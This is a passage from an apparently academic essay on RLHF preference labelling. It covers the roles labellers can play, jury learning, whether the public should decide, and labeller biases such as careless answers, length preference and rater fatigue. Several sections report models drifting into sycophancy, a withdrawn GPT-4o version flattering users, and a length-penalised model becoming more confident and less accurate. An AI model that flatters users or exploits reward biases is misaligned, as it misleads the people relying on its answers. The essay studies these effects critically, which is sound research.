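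The obvious objection is that the developer writes the task, pays the labellers and can end the arrangement. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then let them make their own decisions. The comparison is limited, because a law often protects an agency from interference, while a panel of labellers has only the protection the developer chose to give it.

### What each role requires

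The table sets out Coyne's recommendations and applies his reasoning to the 100 labellers who split 60 to 40 over the job question.

| Role | Whom to select | A fitting question | How to check the labels | What the 60/40 split means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Which answer better fits our policy? | Compare them with the developer's own labels | One side has misread the developer |
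| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this advice sound? | See how often labellers agree | One side is mistaken, probably the smaller one |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | What would people here think of this answer? | Avoid agreement rates and the developer's labels | The community is divided, and the 60% is itself the finding |
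| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the assistant answer this way? | Avoid agreement rates and the developer's labels | The group needs a fair rule for settling the matter |

Labellers who are all trying to copy one developer's judgments or detect the same fact should agree, so a low agreement rate is a warning sign. Disagreement is expected in a sample of a divided public, so a developer that removes the outliers deletes some of the views it set out to measure.

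Majority voting is most clearly justified when the question has a factual answer. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent judges is more reliable than one judge if each is right more than half the time. With three labellers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 78% of the time. If each is right less than half the time, adding labellers makes the majority less reliable. When each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right about 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time.

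Anthropic's 2022 data contain a hint of both effects. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the company's researchers agreed slightly more often with the largest reward model than with the crowdworkers whose choices it had learned from. Fitting one model to many people's choices may have averaged out individual slips, although the researchers suspected that the sample was a poor one. But their reward models also strongly preferred a confident, inaccurate account of US presidential elections to an admission of ignorance. Pooling does nothing about errors that most labellers share. (The researchers had written the inaccurate answer themselves, and the reward models had learned only from model-written text, so unfamiliarity may be part of the explanation.)

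To gather evidence about a community's views, Coyne suggests asking, among other questions, whether the community would find a response offensive. That question suits people who know the community well, but it could mislead if the developer put it to a representative sample, whose members should report their own views instead. If 60% of a community finds a word offensive and everybody knows this, all of them should answer yes to "Would most people here find this offensive?", and the labels would show unanimity instead of a 60/40 split.

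### What developers wanted from their labellers

Coyne's clearest example of extension is InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", since they instructed the labellers, whom they had also screened for agreement with themselves. Instructions to labellers can affect a model more than the developer intended. The researchers told labellers to reward humility about uncertain answers, and suspected that this was partly why the model hedged even on simple questions.

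The researchers listed other influences, including the preferences of the labellers and of the customers who supplied prompts. The early customers came from a waiting list that started with OpenAI employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks. The researchers said they were not claiming that they, the labellers or the customers were the right source of preferences.

Coyne sees an inconsistency in InstructGPT's screening, because OpenAI also asked applicants how well they could recognise speech that different groups would find sensitive. That ability looks like a qualification for giving evidence. But elsewhere he allows an exception for cases where the developer itself wants to follow an outside standard. If OpenAI wanted its model to respect what various groups find offensive, people who could recognise it were suitable stand-ins, and the two tests are more consistent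 than he suggests.

Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" "as they see fit". Coyne sees this, together with the way Anthropic chose the workers, as an example of the evidence role. The researchers gave a more modest reason. They wanted to test training techniques and were not trying to define the terms. Many different sets of preferences could have served that purpose. So the phrase gives fairly weak support to the idea that Anthropic treated the workers as a source of knowledge about harm, and none to the idea that it gave them authority.

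Coyne also thinks Anthropic weakened the workers' independence by discussing hard cases with them on Slack. In their main account of the channel, the researchers instead describe it as a way to check that pay was fair and let workers report problems. They did caution against relying on human feedback for honesty, or for any goal where human judgement isn't the best source of information, because people stop penalising a model's errors once they become subtle enough.

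DeepMind divided the work differently for Sparrow, a research chatbot. It broke good behaviour down into rules and asked labellers about each one separately, according to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). One rule, for example, prohibited financial advice. Coyne classes these labels as evidence, since whether a response contains financial advice is close to a factual question. The labellers had no say in whether an assistant should give such advice. The researchers set the rules after studying earlier work on harmful language and consulting experts. DeepMind called the rules preliminary in *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) and wrote that a better set would need input from experts, users and affected groups.

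DeepMind also had labellers choose the answer they liked most, and trained one reward model on those choices and another on the rule judgements. For factual answers, it asked them whether the answer was plausible and whether the cited source supported it, because even experts find correctness hard to verify. Sparrow passed both tests 78% of the time. That figure measures what labellers found believable, so a plausible falsehood with a misleading source could pass.

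VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn’t deploying its new AI chatbot* quotes Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's researchers, on the need to ask a wider range of people, including some who know the subject of a particular conversation. Asking a wide range of people helps a developer find out what a community thinks or which harms it faces, while subject knowledge helps people judge whether an answer is correct. Coyne's main recommendation is to keep these kinds of judgement separate, using different labellers, instructions and aggregation for each quality a developer wants to train. He concedes that this takes more computing power, and that somebody must still decide how much each quality counts when they conflict.

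These accounts all date from 2022. Developers' later documents describe their labellers so thinly that an outsider can rarely tell which role they have.

### Jury learning

One of Coyne's two examples of authority comes from content moderation. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that classifies online comments as toxic or harmless. It learns to predict how each labeller in a dataset would rate a new comment. The operator then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women with a given mix of ethnic groups. The system draws 100 juries of labellers who fit that description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages.

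The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse the choices of 16. Those juries gave non-White people 2.9 times the representation they had among the dataset's labellers. On average, the juries reached a different verdict from a standard classifier on about 14% of comments. As one would expect, labellers disagreed more about the comments whose verdict changed. Two labellers picked at random disagreed 46% of the time on those comments, and 37% of the time on the rest.

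By Coyne's conditions, though, this is a weak form of authority. The operator decides who sits on the jury, so the jury need not represent the population. The jurors' "votes" are a model's predictions from earlier labels, so the jurors never see the comment and cannot discuss it, refuse to take part or change their minds. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could exclude a relevant group or seat racist jurors. They propose that organisations publish the make-up of their juries so that people can contest it, as US lawyers can contest the removal of a juror. Publication would reveal a choice that ordinary majority voting hides, but the operator would still make that choice.

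### Four test cases

To choose a role, Coyne asks what would make an answer right. If a fact settles the question, he recommends that labellers provide evidence about the facts, and if a community's beliefs settle it, that they provide evidence about those beliefs. If reasonable people still disagree and no standard settles the matter, the developer has to choose between extension and authority on other grounds, such as ownership, accountability and democratic legitimacy.

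Whether a model has stated the correct dose of a medicine is a factual question. Coyne recommends treating labels as evidence here, because developers know no more about the answer than labellers do. This works only if the labellers are pharmacists or doctors, since general contractors are no better placed to judge than the developer's staff. Whether the assistant should give doses to anonymous users at all is a separate question. Pharmacists can estimate how often this would hurt someone, but their expertise doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable in exchange for useful information.

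Coyne recommends finding out what the community thinks about offensive words in popular songs. A survey might show that 20% of people object to an assistant quoting a certain lyric. The developer must decide which community to ask, whether 20% is enough to leave the word out, and whether it matters if most of the objectors belong to the group the word insults. Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving extra weight to a minority group's preferences when a text disproportionately affects that group. Evidence can inform these decisions, but the developer will still have to make them if nobody else has the authority.

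Coyne assigns tone to the developer because there is no correct answer to whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral, the company owns the product, and its reputation is at stake. Labellers might still supply useful evidence about what customers like. Leaving tone to the developer seems right for choices like how often to use exclamation marks, but tone can also affect users' interests. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 was too flattering, which is a problem of tone, and owning the model is a poor reason to let a company decide alone how much it should flatter people.

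The political case is the hardest. Coyne asks whether an assistant should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer, and recommends the authority role. He accepts that there is a fact about who won, but he is concerned that the choice to answer or refuse has consequences for democracy, and thinks the public should have a binding say in it. A representative panel could reasonably decide whether the assistant discusses elections, but it couldn't make a false statement about the result true. Its authority would therefore need limits, which Coyne allows for. He does not specify whether the panel should represent Americans or everyone who uses the assistant.

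### Why authority and extension conflict

Coyne thinks some roles can go together. A court jury, for instance, may deserve obedience both because it tends to find the truth and because the court drew it at random. But he argues that no label can exercise authority over a developer and extend its judgement at the same time. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Under authority, labels bind the developer because the labellers represent the public.
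2. They can do this only if their judgements are independent of what the developer wants.
3. Under extension, the developer selects people who agree with it, trains them on its own examples and overrules them when they depart from its view.
4. Each of these practices suppresses independent judgement.
5. A developer that uses them on a question therefore removes the basis for the labellers' authority over it.

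Screening can turn a minority view into the majority view among labellers. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen people apply. On a contested question, 400 share the developer's view and 600 oppose it. The screening test passes 90% of those who agree with the developer and 30% of those who don't. That leaves 360 supporters and 180 opponents, so a view held by 40% of the public has a two-thirds majority on the panel. Even if every remaining labeller answers sincerely, the result will favour the developer's view.

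The fourth premise is too strong if it covers every kind of screening. Without learning much about applicants' politics, a developer could test whether they read both responses and notice an obvious contradiction. It would still need to check that the test did not exclude some groups more than others, such as people working in a second language. A developer could also control one question and hand over another without contradicting the argument. Labellers can extend the judgement of someone other than the developer. In Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public choose principles and a model applies them, so the model extends the public's judgement.

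### Responsibility laundering

The conflict matters most when a developer publicly claims that others made the decision. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", adapting the term "agency laundering" from Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham. A developer launders responsibility when it advertises its labellers as independent experts or representatives of the public while keeping much of the control that goes with extension. If the model then harms someone, the labellers appear partly to blame, although the developer effectively made the decision.

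Suppose a company announces that a panel of 1,000 citizens wrote its policy on election questions. If the company also chose the options, dropped panellists who gave unexpected answers and reserved the right to ignore the result, the announcement would be misleading even if all 1,000 people voted. To show this, a critic would need to know both what the company claimed and how much control it kept, but companies usually disclose far less about their control.

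Coyne presents laundering as a risk and does not accuse any developer of it. InstructGPT would be a poor example, because its researchers admitted they were training the model towards their own preferences. A company that openly uses extension may be deciding too much by itself, but it is not hiding who decides.

### Should the public decide?

Coyne argues for authority on grounds of legitimacy. Extension lets a small group of designers, whom nobody chose for the purpose, decide how a model treats everyone else, which he thinks risks elitism and paternalism. His argument is strongest for contested questions that affect many people. If such a question has no correct answer, the designers cannot justify deciding it by claiming to know more than other people.

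Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the general demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment. He raises five objections, the first being that the demand rests on weak grounds. He would rather rely on existing political institutions, and he worries that wider participation would add a layer of bureaucracy. Applied to labelling, this suggests that a country that wants to control how assistants discuss elections can pass a law through legislators who, unlike any panel of labellers, have won votes.

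This is a serious objection to a panel with broad powers. It is weaker for the many questions that are too small or too changeable for legislation, such as how an assistant should answer the question about the boss. It is also weaker because an assistant may operate in dozens of countries with different laws, but that is a problem for panels too, since they have no single public to represent.

Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics generally in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, which examines eight arguments against democratising AI that they consider plausible at first sight but mistaken. They accept that democratisation may have drawbacks but object to dismissing it too early. They also point out that people still disagree about what "democratising AI" means. This matters here because Himmelreich argues against broad and deep participation in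 the governance of AI, while Coyne's proposal is much narrower. Objections to mass participation don't automatically apply to a few hundred randomly chosen people ruling on specific questions.

A different worry is that a majority would impose its values on everyone else. Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* criticises a "homogenizing" idea of democracy, which treats the majority's values as the true ones and pushes minorities to go along. The danger is greater in RLHF than in an ordinary vote, because training can turn a 60% preference into an answer the model gives almost every time. Ouyang and colleagues raised the possibility of separate or adjustable models for groups with different values. That would reduce the pressure on minorities, but they noted that each group's model could still affect people outside the group.

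Finally, Coyne sets out a case, without fully endorsing it, for leaving both the decision and the blame with the developer. Under extension, the developer is plainly responsible for what the model does. The evidence and authority roles spread responsibility, because the developer can reply that it had good reason to defer to the experts or the panel. If the labellers can't reasonably be blamed either, an injured user may have nobody to hold responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

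This is a good reason to make the developer answerable, but a weaker reason to let it decide everything. Blame has little effect unless a court, a regulator or the public can impose it, so the argument depends on the outside institutions that Himmelreich favours. A developer could also publicly commit to following a panel's verdict on one contested question while accepting liability for harm caused by the model it chose to release. This would give the public a say and still let injured users sue the developer. None of the 2022 language-model projects offered its labellers such an arrangement.

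## Labeller bias, careless answers and honest disagreement

Whatever role labellers are given, the developer gets back a list of their choices, and identical lists can have different causes. For example, ten labellers might compare two responses to the earlier question about telling the boss. Response A weighs both sides, and response B advises silence. Six labellers pick A and four pick B.

### Four ways to get six votes to four

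The split could come from random error. Perhaps all ten labellers prefer A when they read carefully, but each misreads or misclicks 30% of the time. Seven votes for A would then be typical, and six or fewer would occur about a third of the time. Collecting more labels solves this problem, because about 700 of 1,000 such labellers would pick A, and the majority vote would match the preference they all share.

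Or perhaps only two of the ten have a preference, both for A, and the other eight guess because they have to choose. If the guesses divide evenly, the result is again six to four. Asking 1,000 such people would give about 600 to 400, a more precise count that still wouldn't show that most of them were guessing. A "no preference" button would help far more, since the result would be two votes for A, none for B and eight abstentions.

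Labeller bias, a systematic tilt that the reward model was not meant to learn, can produce the same record. Suppose the labellers would favour B by six to four if the responses were equally long, but A is twice the length. Two people mistake length for effort, so A wins six to four, and collecting more labels would only reinforce that result.

Finally, six labellers may think openness at work usually helps, while four think employers can't be trusted with such news. Each labeller could defend their choice and would make it again. Neither group has made an error, so a developer that drops the four labels only hides the disagreement.

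A developer could ask the same ten people again a month later or show them versions of equal length. In these made-up cases, it would find the following.

| Cause of the split | Labellers who repeat their choice | Result at equal length | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | About 58% | Still leans to A | More labels |
| No opinion | About 60% | Still leans to A | A "no preference" option |
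| Tilt towards length | Nearly all | B leads | A correction for length |
| Difference in values | Nearly all | No change | A fair rule for deciding |

Real data mix these causes. Repeating a question once also can't separate random error from a lack of opinion, because people repeat their answers at nearly the same rate in both cases. With several repeats per person, the developer could see whether everyone is slightly inconsistent or a few people answer consistently while the rest guess. Neither check would catch biased labellers, since they repeat their bias.

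### Answers with no opinion behind them

Survey researchers met this problem long before AI developers did. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave close to random answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues apply his idea to preference labels in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), written for the machine-learning conference ICML. People without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The researchers accept that labellers probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They worry more about value-laden and unfamiliar questions, and want developers to check whether labels contain preferences before arguing about how to combine the labels.

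One proposal is to test a labeller's consistency in four ways: repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the two responses, or ask about several items that concern the same value. Answers that change over time suggest that the labeller has no opinion, while answers that change with the wording suggest an opinion formed on the spot. None of these tests catches a labeller who always reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant "emotionally supportive". Detecting this misreading requires interviews or a statistical comparison of how different groups use the word.

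The researchers first applied the test over time to PRISM, a public collection of rated chatbot conversations. They found 44 cases in which a person had given scores at least 15 points apart, on a 100-point scale, to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt. The average gap was 35 points. They sorted the cases into four categories.

| Category | Meaning | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
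|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion behind the answer | One reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement built from whatever stood out at the time | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Carelessness or confusion about the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen labellers |
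| Genuine preference | A real view, possibly still unsettled | A model's agreement with a political statement got 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it, keeping the disagreement |

Ghafouri and colleagues could not observe what labellers were thinking, so their sorting can't establish that more than half of unstable labels have no opinion behind them. They judged instead whether a stable preference about the content was plausible. They put all 18 cases of small talk in the non-attitude category because they could not think of a reason to care about a greeting. A labeller might still have scored the greeting low after seeing a warmer one, or entered the wrong score by mistake. The 44 cases also don't give an overall rate of missing opinions. The researchers examined only inconsistent scores, and they acknowledge that they can't estimate how common missing opinions are among consistent ones.

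For their test of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (harmless) to 100. These are not preference labels in the usual sense, because people judged requests and not responses. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out seven pairs of similar requests and counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more. Of 673 pairs of scores, 240 (36%) were inconsistent.

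That figure is too high. In four of the seven pairs, the researchers thought one request was more harmful than the other. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" came from people who scored the more harmful request higher, as the researchers expected.

The three pairs that they considered equivalent are better evidence. On these, 17% of the score pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently. However, one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and a nuclear engineer might disagree about the reactor requests.

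Averaging across people does not always remove the instability seen in the equivalent pairs. In a pair about reverse-engineering software, 22% of people moved by more than 30 points, but the individual swings cancelled out and the two averages were only 1.1 points apart. In the reactor pair, 24% moved that far, and the averages differed by 14.9 points because one wording alarmed people more than the other.

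### Unstable answers and weak preferences

People who answer inconsistently may still have a preference. Someone who picks A three times out of four may weakly prefer A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such answers can be defensible. Scores may also be less stable than choices. The person who scored the reply about Kanye West 87 and then 54 might have preferred it to a rival response both times, and RLHF usually needs only the comparison.

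Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested how much people's answers depend on the form of the question. They had 33 computer-science students judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, with two students judging each pair. The students rated each response from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two or marked "no preference". The researchers deliberately kept the instructions vague.

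Two students made the same choice 59% of the time, and a student's choices matched that same student's ratings about as often, 60% of the time. Most of the mismatches between a student's own choices and ratings were mild, with a preference in one format and a tie in the other. Only 12% were outright reversals, compared with 19% between two different students choosing from the same pair.

About 20% of the choices were "no preference", and an interface that forces a choice would have turned each of those into a vote for one response. Students disagreed strongly about roughly 10% of responses when rating and 13% of pairs when choosing, but the two sets overlapped little. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the format matters more than the individual item. They found no evidence that choosing gives better data than rating, although developers often assume it does. The students may differ from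 professional labellers, who get more practice.

### Whom the filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent labellers reverses the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests, and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. If they are right, inconsistent labellers change what models learn about safety.

However, this part of the study uses a different measure of inconsistency, and it never asks anybody the same question twice. Three language models sorted the requests into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each labeller and theme with at least five requests, the researchers calculated

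inconsistency = variance of the labeller's scores within the theme / expected variance in a random set of the same labeller's scores

A value near 1 means the theme did not affect how much the scores varied, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

A labeller who gives every request about self-harm 90 and every request about finance 20 has an inconsistency of zero, because her scores never vary within a theme. Another labeller reads each request closely and gives scores from 10 to 90 in every theme, depending on what the request asks for. His inconsistency is close to 1, although he might give the same scores next month. Li and colleagues had a language model write versions of each request that ranged from benign to unambiguously harmful, so requests on one theme should often get different scores, and the second labeller is arguably doing the job better.

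The headline figures also come from comparing two halves of the labellers, not from removing a few bad ones. The researchers split the labellers at the median inconsistency, and the half with lower inconsistency gave scores 13.19 points higher on average. Dropping the other half would raise the overall mean by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

They decided each verdict by repeatedly drawing five labellers and taking the majority, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everybody, drawing only from the more consistent half of labellers changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The published figure of 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150, though no developer would apply both filters at once.

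Some verdicts would probably change if a developer dropped a random half, and the researchers don't report that comparison. Majorities were also unusually easy to overturn in this dataset, because Li and colleagues chose 64% of the requests from the middle three of eleven levels of harm to get cases on which people disagree.

The filter clearly removes lenient labellers, since the correlation between inconsistency and mean harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a directional bias, in which unstable judgements pull the average towards permissiveness. Their data are equally consistent with the explanation that people who distinguish between requests on the same theme find more of them acceptable. In that case, the filter would remove labellers with a legitimate view and leave a stricter majority. Part of the correlation may also be arithmetic, because someone who scores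 most harmful-sounding requests near 100 has little room to vary.

Li and colleagues found that more educated, male or liberal labellers tended to give lower harm ratings, but the filter doesn't seem to remove them disproportionately. Ghafouri and colleagues found that education, gender, politics and a dozen other traits barely predicted inconsistency among 97 labellers. A developer that used the filter would therefore lose lenient people from many groups, and checking the remaining panel's demographics would not reveal the loss. The researchers themselves write that it is still an open question whether the filter improves a reward model.

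### Longer answers

The most familiar labeller bias is a preference for longer answers. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), Singhal and colleagues showed in 2024 that a reward based on length alone could reproduce most of RLHF's improvement over the imitation stage. The reward models had learned from the labels to score long answers higher, and training then optimised for length.

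Newer measurements find much milder biases in the data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) compares chosen and rejected responses in human preference data and finds that the chosen ones were only slightly longer on average and slightly more positive in tone. Refusing a request made little difference. *PIKA* (2025) reports a similar check on a reward model, using 5,000 prompts with five responses each. The preferred responses averaged 5,343 characters and the rejected ones 4,969, a difference of 7.5%. The reward model preferred the longest of the five responses 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if its choices were unrelated to length.

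These results are compatible with Singhal's, because training can amplify a small bias in the labels. The checks also used existing responses, while a model in training can start writing much longer ones.

A preference for longer responses is not always a bias, either. Response A may be longer because it asks about the user's situation, which some labellers value for good reason. Preferring a feature is a bias only if the feature has nothing to do with quality, which a developer has to check. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students, for instance, preferred the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%. The first responses were probably better, rather than favoured for their position, since the students had also rated them higher when judging each response individually.

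### Confident and persuasive answers

Correcting for length can bring out another tilt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, against one of the Skywork reward models, and subtracted a penalty for length:

new reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ at 4, an answer of 300 tokens (words or parts of words) loses 12 points. The researchers ran the training four times at each of three settings, with λ at 0, 4 and 8. Without the penalty (λ at 0), the model's expressed confidence and accuracy did not change. With it, the answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and the model got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its results on a multiple-choice test stayed the same.

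The researchers call this reward bias substitution. Length and confidence both raise the reward, so when the developer stops one from doing so, training increases the other. A simpler mechanism could also contribute. Caveats and working through a question before answering it both take up words, so a model trained to be brief may drop them. Either way, users get answers that sound surer and are more often wrong. The experiment is weaker evidence about human labellers, because language models produced most of the labels used to train the Skywork reward models.

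Anthropic's reward models favoured a confident false account of US elections, which suggests that human labellers reward confidence too. A persuasive error is especially hard to find in the labels. Suppose response B cites a nonexistent law that forbids employers to punish people who look for another job. Labellers who believe the citation will still believe it next month, so they pass every consistency test. If the citation is more likely than not to convince each labeller, more labels make the result worse. The developer needs people who know employment law, or labellers with the time and pay to look it up.

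### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they already believe. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* summarises the evidence that labels contribute to it. Perez and colleagues found that sycophantic behaviour tended to increase with model size. Sharma and colleagues then showed it in several commercial assistants and found that, in existing human preference data, labellers were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues showed mathematically that, roughly, training makes a model more sycophantic when, among the responses it already tends to write, those that endorse the user's belief get higher scores on average.

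The strength of this bias probably depends on how the labelling task is set up. Anthropic's crowdworkers held the conversations themselves, so a response that agreed with the user agreed with the labeller. InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged responses to strangers, so they had less reason to favour flattery. If this is right, thumbs-up clicks from ordinary users should be more biased towards agreement than contractors' labels are.

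A developer could test for it by changing the opinion in the prompt. The user says "I believe in being open with my boss" in one version and "I never trust employers" in the other. If votes for A rise with the first and fall with the second, the labellers are following the user. That may be reasonable for advice, since a person's attitudes are part of the situation, but it isn't for a question of fact, so factual prompts are the better test. The method needs two sets of labels for every prompt tested.

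Sycophancy can also be linked to response length. Lamparth and colleagues found this link in responses from eight language models, so correcting for either sycophancy or length may disturb the other.

### Tired or distressed labellers

The biases described so far depend on features of the response, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* raises the possibility that labels also depend on how the labeller is feeling. The paper suggests that people who work for long periods under strain, or with distressing material, may come to favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation.

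Suppose 20% of labels come from people in such a state, and being in that state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the validating response. If labels would otherwise be evenly split, 53% will favour the validating response, and collecting more labels won't correct this. With β at 0.1, that could take a model from giving the validating response half the time to giving it about 77% of the time.

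Shared working conditions would make the shift harder to detect, because a group of labellers who resemble each other provides less information than its size suggests. To estimate how many independent people a sample is worth, survey statisticians divide the number of people by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. For 1,000 labellers in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so they are worth about 48 independent people. The correlation does not make the shift larger.

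All these values are illustrative. The proposal is a framework and contains no data on labellers. It takes most of its evidence of psychological strain from content moderation, and acknowledges that there is much less evidence about people who rank responses. The planned pilot would compare three stages of an open model, Tülu 3, on 200 prompts to test whether the proposed measures of emotional style work reliably. The pilot could not show that a labeller's state had caused anything, particularly since GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model.

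Distressing material could plausibly bias labellers' preferences, but the size of the effect is not yet known. The direct test is to see whether the same people's preferences change as they spend more time on such material, which requires records that only developers and their suppliers hold. Ordinary fatigue would be easier to study, because a developer with labeller identities and timestamps could repeat a few items early and late in a shift. If the choices drifted in one direction, shorter shifts would be a sensible remedy, and would be good for the labellers regardless.

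### Labels from a chatbot

Labellers asked to write a model answer can paste one in from a chatbot, and those asked to compare two answers can ask a chatbot which is better. Paying by the task encourages both. The developer then pays human rates for feedback from an AI model that it did not choose and may not be able to identify.

Labellers who paste in a chatbot's verdict can make a dataset look better by raising the agreement rate and hiding honest disagreement. For example, six of ten labellers might prefer answer A and four prefer B. If three of those four ask the same chatbot and paste in its verdict for A, the split becomes nine to one. Very fast answers are one warning sign, though an experienced labeller may simply be quick. Banning AI assistants may remove something useful, since the labellers for Skywork-Reward-V2 used them openly. A developer that allows them at least knows which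 assistant the labellers used.

Others replace the human labellers with AI judges, which have biases of their own. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that GPT-4 also preferred long answers when it acted as a judge. Ghafouri and colleagues add that the order of the responses can sway AI judges, so careful developers shuffle it. They also note that a judge's agreement with human labels means nothing on items where the human labellers were guessing.

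Dsouza and Kovatchev had language models label the same pairs as their students. The models agreed with each other more than the students did. They agreed moderately well with the students on which response was better, but poorly on how much better. High agreement between AI judges may just mean that they learned similar things from similar text. By the formula for grouped labellers, ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

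A model judge that always gives the same verdict on the same pair of responses will pass every repeat test, even if the verdict is wrong. It may also favour its own style, and the model it trains could then pick up that style even if no human labeller asked for it.

### What the remedies cost

Repeating some items is the cheapest check. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 5% to 8% of each labeller's items should be repeats, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 500 extra labels at $0.50 each add $250 to a budget of $5,000. But they also want 15 to 20 repeats per person, and at 5% a labeller has to complete at least 300 items to reach 15. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate. A labeller whose true consistency is 80% could easily score 70% or 90%, so a strict cut-off would remove some good labellers by chance. A volunteer who labels 50 pairs would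 see only two or three repeats, which is enough to check the project as a whole but not that person.

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that rewording items as well as repeating them adds 15% to 25% to the cost, and that a full study, with interviews and retests after a week or two, adds over 50%. They also estimate that a skilled person needs two to four hours to write 1,000 reworded pairs, which is surely too optimistic because it allows at most 15 seconds for each pair. Adding a "no preference" option costs almost nothing, but the developer gets fewer usable comparisons for its money.

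Clearer instructions help when labellers disagree about what a word means. Instead of asking which response has "higher quality", a developer can ask separately whether each is accurate, complete and clearly written, though labellers then make three judgements instead of one. Precise instructions also move labellers towards the developer's own view, which is a loss if the developer wanted to know what the labellers thought. Instructions alone may not be enough, since Anthropic's workers chose dead links despite a warning.

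Expert labels are the best remedy for persuasive errors, but their cost is easy to underestimate because experts need time to check each answer as well as a higher rate. Comparisons in WebGPT took ten minutes on average. A specialist who charges $60 an hour and spends that long checking an answer costs $10 per label, compared with the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues estimated for ordinary human data. It makes sense to reserve specialists for questions that have a correct answer.

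Length controls need no new labels, and they can work well by the usual measures. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites a correction that raised the average score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on RewardBench, a standard test. Another correction, applied to an AI judge's ranking of chatbots, raised that ranking's correlation with a public ranking based on users' votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

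Checking for side effects takes most of the effort. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or went too far. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the set, because the trained model will write responses that are not in it. They reviewed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported the evidence needed to tell. To get that evidence, a developer has to use the corrected reward to train a model, or at least to select among many new responses, and then measure accuracy, confidence and sycophancy as well as length.

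## Whether the choice of labellers changes the model

Suppose a developer has dealt with careless answers and corrected for length, so that the disagreements left in its labels are ones people would stand by. If 1,500 people from around the world then replace forty contractors, the assistant ought to come out different. It will do so only if four things are true:

1. The groups prefer different responses.
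2. The responses on offer differ in ways that let people show it.
3. The aggregation rule passes the difference on to the reward model.
4. Training carries the difference into what the model writes.

If any one of these fails, the developer ends up with a more varied group of labellers and much the same assistant.

### How much groups differ

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people from 75 countries through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person filled in a survey about their background and values, then held about six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".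 The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and links every score to a profile of the person who gave it, which a basic comparison record lacks.

Survey participants largely agreed that it is important for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed more about whether a model's values matter, with an average of 54 and answers spread across most of the scale. Changing the labellers should therefore make little difference to how strongly a reward model favours factual answers, unless some labellers are better at spotting errors. It could make much more difference on moral and political questions.

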